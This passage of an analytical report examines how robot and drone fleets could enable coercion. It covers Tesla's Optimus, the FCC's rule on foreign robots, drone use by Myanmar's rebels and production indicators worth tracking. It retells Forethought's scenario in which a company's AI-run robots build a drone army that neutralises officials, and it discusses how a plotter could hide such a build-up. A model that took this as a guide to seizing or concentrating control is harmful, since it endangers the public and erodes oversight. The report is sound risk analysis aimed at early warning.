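| Physical possession | A place on its owner's premises | The owner |

Developing software takes much longer than installing it, which may take an afternoon. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise ordinary tasks and to train its software on the results, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Robots would presumably need practice to learn to restrain a struggling person too, and that practice would be hard to hide from the engineers. Once the software existed, though, the maker could copy it to every compatible robot.

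Fitting the equipment would be slower. If a technician can equip and test ten robots a day, 1,000 technicians would need 100 days to equip a million. Power is another difficulty. Most humanoids that run on batteries need charging after two or three hours. Musk told investors that Optimus could work around the clock because it could stay plugged in, which a robot patrolling a street could not do.

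Owners could lock the robots in or switch them off, and they would have a financial reason to, since a robot on patrol does no work for them. An economy that depends on robots would also suffer if they all left for the army, which limits how many a government could take. But the government might not need many. If a country had 10 million robots, taking 2% of them would give the government 200,000. That is close to the 233,000 that the imaginary country of 50 million would need for everyday policing, if each robot did a quarter of an officer's work per hour.

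Armies have already converted small numbers of commercial robots. According to RethinkX, the US Marine Corps has tested four-legged robots carrying remote-controlled weapons and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's army showed a rifle-armed robot dog at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. Several armies have modified robots from Unitree, which says it did not authorise the changes. A maker's refusal therefore does not prevent conversion by an army that has the robots in its own workshops and time to work on them.

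RethinkX adds that by "army" it means the capacity for one, and that combat would require weapons, tougher machines and secure command links. With that qualification, the claim is plausible for a government that has months to prepare and the legal power to requisition private property, but much less plausible for a plotter who needs the robots overnight. The claim also describes a future fleet, since the world had fewer than 60,000 working humanoids in the autumn of 2026.

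### Building a force in secret

A plotter could build his own robots instead of using other people's. Forethought observes that building a private army today is slow and visible because it takes many people, and that the authorities would stop it long before it could challenge a national army. Advanced AI could remove that protection if it designed weapons that robots then built, since there would be no workers to report what was happening.

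In Forethought's scenario, a company's AI systems automate their own development and then replace all its employees. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. A head of state could try something similar by misusing procurement rules to equip a personal guard.

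Whether anyone would notice depends largely on the size of the force. The table applies Denain and Rivière's estimates of factory space and gear supply to forces of humanoids built within one year. The electricity column assumes each robot draws 800 watts while working and works half the time.

| Humanoids built in a year | Factory floor | Share of the world's planetary reducers | Average power to run them |
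|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 80,000 square feet | 1.4% | 3 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 1.1 million square feet | 20% | 40 megawatts |
| 1 million | 11 million square feet | 200% | 400 megawatts |

Nobody could build the largest force without first expanding the world's supply of gears. Suppliers and competitors would also notice an order for a fifth of all planetary reducers. But 7,200 robots, enough to replace three battalions if each did a quarter of a soldier's work, would need only a factory about the size of a football pitch and few enough gears that the order would look routine. Electricity use would reveal little in either case, since many ordinary factories and data centres use as much.

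Large projects are easy to see when nobody tries to hide them. Teslarati reports that a drone operator has filmed the steel frame of Tesla's robot factory in Texas, and it names three companies approved to supply Optimus parts. A plotter could rent existing buildings and split his orders among several companies, but each extra supplier or landlord would be another possible leak.

Small drones are easier to hide than humanoids. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 FPV drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries. The preparations took about a year and a half, and Russia's security services did not stop them. An operation with 100,000 drones would involve far more deliveries and, unless machines did the work, far more people.

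In Forethought's scenario, the company can build its factories and robots openly because both have an obvious commercial purpose, and it hides only what it might do with them. Inspectors could count every robot and still miss the danger if they didn't know who could change the software. Forethought therefore recommends that governments closely oversee weapons development and buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough machines to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would make it less likely that one hidden loyalty or software flaw affected the whole force. A determined leader could remove some of these rules, which also have drawbacks, but Forethought expects that many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity arose.

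### Musk's remarks about a "robot army"

On the October 2025 call, Musk raised the question of who would control a large robot fleet. An investor had asked what was holding up Optimus. Musk talked at length about the difficulty of making hands and finding suppliers, then asked whether shareholders could later remove him if he built "this enormous robot army". He said he wanted "a strong influence over that robot army, not control, but a strong influence", and would not feel comfortable building it without that.

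Bloomberg Government's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that Musk returned to the subject at the end of the call, interrupting the finance chief, who was asking shareholders to approve a new pay package for him. Musk wanted a share of the votes in the mid-20s per cent, enough to sway decisions but not so much that shareholders couldn't dismiss him if he went insane. He complained about ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Many index funds follow their recommendations, and he feared that this could lead to his dismissal.

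In the AlphaStreet transcript, Musk predicted that the robots would perform surgery and help end poverty, and nobody suggested that they would fight or police anyone. "Robot army" appears to have been his name for a very large workforce. The remarks still matter for coercion because Tesla's shareholders elect the board, which appoints the person who runs the company. Whoever wins those votes would have great influence over the software of every robot that Tesla can update.

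Shareholders approved the package two weeks later with 75% of the vote, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla shareholders approve Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package* (2025). One of its targets is to sell a million robots. If Musk met every target, he would hold 28.8% of the votes, slightly more than the share he had named. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, said the package was less about pay than about voting influence. Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, who oversees the state's public pension fund, called it "pay for unchecked power".

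Musk could gain far more control from a merger of Tesla and his rocket company, SpaceX, than from the pay package. In November 2026, committees at both companies were considering this, but the companies had not agreed a deal. Musk then had about 20% of the votes at Tesla and 85% at SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction* cites an estimate by the bank Barclays that he would own 37% of the combined company and control 56% of its votes, because some SpaceX shares carry ten votes each. With 56% he could outvote all the other shareholders combined, so they could no longer fire him if he went insane. Courts and regulators could still restrain him, and employees could refuse his instructions.

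Tesla plans to deliver its first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, so for now it would own most of the robots it makes. It has not explained how it would share control with later owners. Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 shows off a cleaner, factory-ready design* describes code in Tesla's phone app for a key that would let owners use their phones with the robot, and for a screen asking permission to collect video in their homes. Unreleased code is weak evidence of what Tesla will sell, but it suggests that a household could operate its robot while Tesla stayed connected to it.

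### Robots from abroad

A government that buys its robots abroad may not fully control them. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, so most buyers would depend on China for software updates and spare parts. Suppose a small autocracy replaces its 20,000 riot police with the same number of Chinese robots. The ruler would no longer have to keep the officers content, but he would have to satisfy the supplier and perhaps the Chinese government. He could stockpile parts and disconnect the robots from the maker's servers, but the fleet would then shrink as robots broke down and software faults went unfixed.

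Suppliers have already limited what foreign armies can do. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had the sea drones and the crews, but it also needed a connection that a private foreign company could withhold. Outsiders may also be able to access the machines, since researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in commercial robots.

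On 28 July 2026, the FCC, the American communications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. Its notice (FCC, 2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use data from such robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". Listed equipment cannot receive the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The only exceptions are robots that the Department of War approves.

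The rule applies to every foreign country, although Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) expects it to affect China most. It blocks only new models, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Owners can keep the robots they have, and shops can continue to import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised. The rule does not restrict purchases by the federal government. A separate measure would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 July as part of the annual defence bill, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026).

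The legal definitions determine how much protection the rule gives. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the rule covers robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have sensors, software and a network connection. The rule excludes fixed industrial robots, as well as drones, which the regulator had restricted separately in December 2025. A robot counts as American if its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029.

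This test does not cover the origin of the software, so a robot built in Ohio from mostly American parts could pass it while running software written and updated in China. The software's origin matters only when the maker of a foreign-produced robot applies for an exemption. The definition therefore does more to encourage American manufacturing than to prevent remote takeover.

Robots that the regulator has already authorised can also keep receiving software updates until at least January 2029. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the regulator as saying that these include fixes for vulnerabilities. Without the fixes, attackers could still exploit known flaws. But allowing updates preserves the maker's access to the robots, which is part of what the security agencies fear.

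An analyst quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the restrictions would not materially slow Chinese humanoid development, because China has a large manufacturing base and can sell to other countries. Those countries will have to decide how much control over their robots they are willing to leave with a Chinese supplier.

### Drones in the hands of a regime's opponents

Cheap drones may weaken governments more than they strengthen them. A rebel group can't build a tank or train a fighter pilot, but it can buy parts for a few hundred dollars and assemble an FPV drone at home, as Ukrainian volunteers have done. It can use the drone to kill an officer from several kilometres away. A regime has to protect its ministers, barracks, power stations and roads all the time, while its opponents can pick one target and choose when to attack it.

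Prices also favour the opponents when the regime uses robots. Suppose rebels need 12 FPV drones to destroy one patrol robot, the number Ukraine received for each Russian casualty in 2025. At $400 each, the drones would cost $4,800. At IDC's average price of $24,400 for a humanoid, the regime would lose about five times as much as the rebels spent, although no officer would die.

Myanmar is the clearest example. After the army seized power in February 2021, resistance groups fitted commercial and agricultural drones with home-made bombs. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies began an offensive in the north in which drones played a large part. The next month a junta spokesman admitted that troops had abandoned some positions and said the rebels had dropped hundreds of bombs from drones. In April 2024 the opposition's parallel government said it had sent about 30 drones against military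 targets in the capital, Naypyidaw. The junta reported no casualties, but its opponents had shown that they could reach its seat of government.

Other groups have used drones against governments. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 had built their own armed drones and used them against his troops during the final offensive. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that the state had built up as part of its security forces, began fighting the army in April 2023. Two years later the army blamed the group for drone strikes on Port Sudan, the government's wartime base. Giving drones to a loyal unit makes it more dangerous if it later changes sides.

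Assad's army was already demoralised and Myanmar's rebels had thousands of fighters on the ground, so these cases do not show that drones won the wars on their own. The state can also regain the advantage. Myanmar's junta bought large numbers of Chinese drones, formed its own drone units and used more jammers, while its air force continued to bomb towns that the rebels had taken. China tightened controls on drone exports and closed border crossings into rebel areas, which made parts scarcer. In April 2025 one rebel army returned the city of Lashio to the junta after Chinese mediation, and the junta recaptured several other towns that year. Even with more drones, the junta still needed soldiers, and it had begun conscripting them in 2024.

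Myanmar's junta could not have cut off the rebels' supply of drone parts by itself, since most came from China. A country that makes motors, batteries and flight controllers at home, as China does, could track who buys them. It could also ban civilian drone flights, so that anyone seen flying a drone would be a suspect. Rebels could avoid jamming by controlling drones through optical fibre, but they would have to smuggle in the fibre too.

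If a regime polices with robots, a jammer strong enough to stop rebel drones might also cut the radio or mobile links that operators need to supervise the robots. Ukraine has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its jammers sometimes bring down its own drones. The regime could give its robots separate frequencies, but the rebels could jam those. It could also let the robots use force without supervision, but then a software fault or a hostile update might go unnoticed until the robots had acted on it.

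## Production counts as a warning sign

A fleet of robots takes years to build, but a company can change the software on all of them in days. Production figures therefore give early warning if the robots are built before the software that makes them useful for coercion. A million robots could be cleaning floors and carrying boxes when better software arrives, and all of them might become capable guards in the same week. If the software comes first, the warning is late, because nobody would buy a million robots until a single one was useful, and by then everyone could see what a robot could do.

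### Machines first or software first

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running without people. Much of their disagreement is about why today's humanoids are not more useful. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, mainly blames the software. If she is right, better AI could immediately use thousands of existing humanoids.

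Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thinks humanoid robots' bodies fall short too. Their hands lack a human sense of touch, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying, however good its software. Lee also expects useful robots to spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus and expected to see them everywhere soon. They worked well but are still far from everywhere. If humanoids spread as slowly, years would pass between the first useful one and a large fleet.

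So far, companies have built humanoids before anyone had much practical use for them. Denain and Rivière found that most demand comes from research and marketing. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, reports that mass production in China has outpaced proven demand. Investors put roughly $3 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, up from $1.4 billion the year before, according to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*. Companies and investors have therefore paid for tens of thousands of robots, though not millions, in the hope that they will become useful.

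If shipments double each year from about 54,000 in 2026, companies will have shipped roughly 180,000 humanoids by the end of 2027 and 390,000 by the end of 2028. So if software improved suddenly before 2028, the world would have too few humanoids to supply the 233,000 that the imaginary country of 50 million might need for its police, but more than enough for Ireland.

### What new software cannot change

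The clearest evidence that software alone can improve a robot comes from tests at the AI company Anthropic. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of the same simulated robots and one real quadruped. The average score across the simulated robots rose from 0.115 with Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 with Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. On ten tasks with the same robotic arm, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could point a cursor at an object and read off the distance.

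In the same tests, however, no model could make the simulated humanoid stand up from the floor. The models did better when they gave high-level commands to a separate program that moved the joints, but none could steer the real quadruped once around an office corridor by sight. One model steered it toward a glass door because the target was reflected in the glass.

Purpose-built systems are better at navigation. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that companies already sell robots that navigate reliably, while most robots that handle objects remain in the laboratory. Few developers have shown that a skill learned with one set of objects carries over to another. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, which would put their work equivalence between 0.1 and 0.33 even on tasks they can do.

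Software probably explains much of the difficulty with objects. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated test with 1,000 household activities, the best team fully completed only 12.4% of the tasks, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Because the test is simulated, flat batteries and worn motors cannot account for the failures. This supports Cotra's view and means a software update could still bring a large improvement.

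But a software update can't make a battery last all day. The best quadrupeds run for about two hours, according to Rivière and Denain, and most humanoids do little better. An update also can't make a 40-kilogram robot strong enough to restrain an adult, or give it the touch sensors that Lee says it lacks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that ground robots would need a huge amount of computing power to drive themselves across a battlefield, and that their autonomy so far mostly covers specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. Software can't make a robot drive itself across a battlefield if it has a weak computer and an unreliable radio link.

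A robot fleet's capacity to coerce depends on what the machines can physically do, as well as on their number and central control. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses, according to Rivière and Denain, and this would be the most alarming fleet in the world if only number and central control mattered. Most of these robots have no arms and carry shelves or parcels across flat floors, so no software update could make them able to search a house.

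A software update to the robots now in use would mostly improve patrolling, watching and recognising people, and let one person supervise more machines. Production figures give early warning of those changes. Robots would probably need new bodies as well to make arrests and carry out searches, so a government that wanted them for this work would still have to wait for factories to build them.

FPV drones are a special case because armies use them up quickly. The Institute for the Study of War argued in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that AI could reduce the Russian and Ukrainian armies' reliance on drone operators, but that neither army yet used AI-enabled drones at scale. Many cheap drones have no computer able to run the software. But Ukraine's army uses about a million FPV drones every five months, so if factories added a suitable computer to every new drone, most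 of the stock could have one within half a year.

### Updates to cars

Cars have a longer record of software updates than robots do. In October 2014 Tesla began selling cars with a camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors that its software did not yet fully use. A year later an update let tens of thousands of them steer themselves on motorways while the driver watched. These cars were already on the road because people had bought them to drive. A count of the cars with those sensors would have shown, up to a year ahead, how many could gain the ability.

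A single software update can also reach almost a whole fleet. In December 2023 Tesla updated about 2 million cars in the United States to give inattentive drivers stronger warnings, after the safety regulator found the existing controls inadequate.

Hardware eventually held Tesla back. In 2016 the company said that all its new cars had the equipment to drive themselves. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had paid for full self-driving.

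Progress towards driverless cars was also slow enough for outsiders to follow. Lee recalls that ten years ago, software from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles as a notable exception among robots, most of which still struggle in unstructured surroundings.

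If robots follow the same course as Tesla's cars, each software update will arrive suddenly, but the abilities behind it will have improved in public for years. Production figures will be most useful as an early warning when robots have better sensors, hands and computers than their current jobs require. Tesla's cars had such spare hardware in 2014. A robot with strong arms would deserve more attention than a much larger number of toys, even if it were sold for dancing.

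### What to track beside output

Output is the easiest number to find, but six others say more about coercion. All six have public sources, each with a serious weakness.

| Measure | Data source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working fleet | Military mission counts; national drone registers | Armies decide what counts as a mission; owners may leave broken drones on the register |
| Share held by security forces | Procurement notices | Secret purchases and purchases through contractors do not appear |
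| Largest share under one command | Company filings on ownership, customers and software | Filings rarely name the people who can approve an update |
| Supervision ratio | American permits for one pilot to fly several drones; California's reports on how often people take over from self-driving test cars | A permit shows what is legal, not what is normal, and neither source covers humanoids |
| Repair capacity | Maintenance contracts; job advertisements for technicians | Armies train their own technicians |
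| Orders for scarce components | Filings by gear makers such as Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco; customs records | Filings rarely identify the final buyer, and sales within a country never pass through customs |

Ukraine's monthly counts of ground-robot missions are the best figures on machines in use. Kabachynskyi took the figures in *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* from Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for defence technology, so they cover only one side of the war and come from that side.

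Mission counts also overstate how many people the robots replace. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that more than 22,000 missions in three months had spared that many soldiers the most dangerous work, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). But a soldier who would otherwise have made 20 supply trips appears 20 times in that total.

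Industry surveys can hide growth in one kind of robot because they combine very different machines. The International Federation of Robotics counted nearly 200,000 professional service robots sold in 2024, 9% more than the year before, according to the American television station WFTV. A rise in patrol robot sales from 1,000 to 10,000 would have added less than 5% to that total. The federation also publishes its figures only once a year, months after the year has ended.

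Customs records are published sooner, often monthly. The international system of customs codes has had a heading for drones since 2022 but has none for humanoids. Gears for robot joints share a code with gearboxes for many other machines. A sudden rise in shipments to one country would therefore justify asking questions, but not much more.

Component orders probably give the longest notice, because a robot maker has to order gears before it can build robots. The supervision ratio matters most but has the weakest data. State of AI, an investor's site, plans to track how often people must intervene, how much maintenance robots need and how much customers use them. Companies seldom publish these figures, which investors want because they show whether a robot saves labour. A government replacing police with robots would need to know the same thing.

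### A false alarm

Suppose a company sells 100,000 small humanoids in one year, nearly twice as many as the world is likely to have shipped in 2026. Most of the buyers run shopping centres, theme parks and events. If each robot worked as well as a police officer, 58,000 could replace the police of the country of 50 million people, so the company would have sold more than enough.

The other measures reduce the number quickly. If 30% of the robots are broken or unused, 70,000 are in working order. If police forces hold 2% of those, they have 1,400. If each is on duty a quarter of the time and does a twentieth as much work per hour as an officer, the 1,400 robots replace about 90 officers. Even if the government seized all 70,000, the robots would do the work of about 4,500 officers, or 3% of the force. This estimate is generous, because a robot of that size cannot hold on to anyone who resists.

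Humanoid robot shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, but most of the robots went to entertainment, research and data collection. Anyone tracking only the total would have treated the increase as a warning sign.

Better hardware would change this judgement. If the 70,000 robots were strong enough for police work and an update raised their work rate from a twentieth of an officer's to a quarter, they could replace about 22,500 officers without the factory making more robots. An analyst should therefore check what the robots could physically do before dismissing them as toys.

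### A palace guard

A small fleet in the right place could add more to the capacity to coerce than 100,000 robots built for entertainment. In July 2023 the commander of Niger's presidential guard detained the president, and the army's leaders backed the coup the next day. A ruler who fears a similar coup could replace most of his guards with machines.

Suppose he has 1,200 guards who each work 1,700 hours a year. If a robot is on duty half the time and does half as much work per hour as a guard, he needs about 930 robots. If each supervisor runs ten robots at a time, 240 people could run them in shifts, and about 50 technicians could repair them. The number of people who could turn on him falls from 1,200 to about 290.

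A purchase of 930 humanoid robots would equal about five days of worldwide shipments in late 2026. The robots would contain about 5,600 planetary reducers, or 0.2% of a year's supply, so the purchase would not show up in production figures or component orders.

No current robot is known to do half of a guard's work, but a palace is one of the easier places for robots to guard. Rivière and Denain found that autonomy works best where people can control the surroundings. A palace has fixed walls, a few gates and room for charging points, and the staff can map every corridor. Robots may therefore become useful to a palace guard well before they can police a city.

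The share under one command is the measure most likely to reveal this case, because one office would command all 930 robots. That would be difficult to find out, since a presidential guard may have a secret budget and its purchases might never appear in procurement notices. The exporting country's customs records could show a shipment, and the guard might stop recruiting or start hiring technicians. None of these signs would prove much alone.

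### The Metaculus questions

Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus released a series of robotics questions in April 2026. The table shows the robotics forecasts listed beside the series announcement on Metaculus in mid-October.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | What it says about coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 | How many robots an army uses |
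| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 | How many robots an army uses |
| Will a state or organisation launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 | Whether output might jump |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 | Who could withhold parts |
| When will robots on sale be able to build IKEA furniture alone? | November 2029 | 32 | When robots can handle varied objects |
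| When will robots on sale be able to build a personal computer alone? | February 2030 | 23 | When robots can do precise work |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house alone? | August 2032 | 16 | When robots can do long outdoor jobs |
| How many of the listed criteria for wide household use will robots meet before 2033? | 3.71 | 18 | Whether homes hold many robots that makers could update |
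| How many drone deliveries will the busiest year before 2031 see? | 500 million | 12 | Very little |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.26 | 15 | Very little |

The two military questions are the most relevant to coercion. Five thousand quadrupeds would be 6% of the number made in 2025, so production is not an obstacle. It is less certain that armies want them. Metaculus' *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000* lists muddy ground as a reason for doubt, along with a report that robot dogs in Ukraine could not hide from Russian troops. The forecast was 40% in June.

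A million ground robots would be a much larger change. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will 1,000,000 unmanned ground vehicles be deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces* gave it a 30% chance in August. The reasons listed there include an estimate that Ukraine will deploy 30,000 in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 480,000 in 2030. To reach a million by then, it would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year, or Russia would have to contribute a large number if the question adds the two armies together.

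With so few forecasters, one or two people can shift a result noticeably, and the quadruped forecast moved by 7 percentage points in one week in October. None of the ten questions covers police or how many machines one person can supervise. A question about coercion within a country might be whether any police force will have 1,000 humanoids on duty without an officer beside each one.

### Official counts

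It is unclear whether any government counts robots to judge how far they could replace soldiers or police. Intelligence agencies may do so in secret. The public frameworks that come closest measure other things.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm or possible harm from AI. One entry, *Milley predicts AI-powered robots will form one-third of US military* (2024), records a forecast by Mark Milley, a retired American general, that robots and other autonomous systems could make up 25 to 33% of US forces within 10 to 15 years. The monitor classifies the forecast as a hazard. It handles such reports one at a time and does not track the total number of machines.

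AI evaluations mostly test what a model can do. Anthropic's robotics tests, for example, measure how well a model controls a given robot, but not how many such robots exist or who owns them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model below that threshold could still run a large fleet of drones or robots.

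Arms control offers a better precedent. The United Nations asks governments to voluntarily report imports and exports of major weapons, including larger armed drones, to its Register of Conventional Arms, but a country that builds its own machines has no imports to declare. Members of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe went further. Every year they told each other how many tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters they held and in which units, and they let foreign inspectors check.

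Russia left that treaty in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it. A similar system for robots would also be harder to run. A tank has one obvious purpose, but warehouse robots can have several, so inspectors would have to decide which ones to count. They would need to know who can update the robots' software, and companies and armies have reasons to keep that secret.
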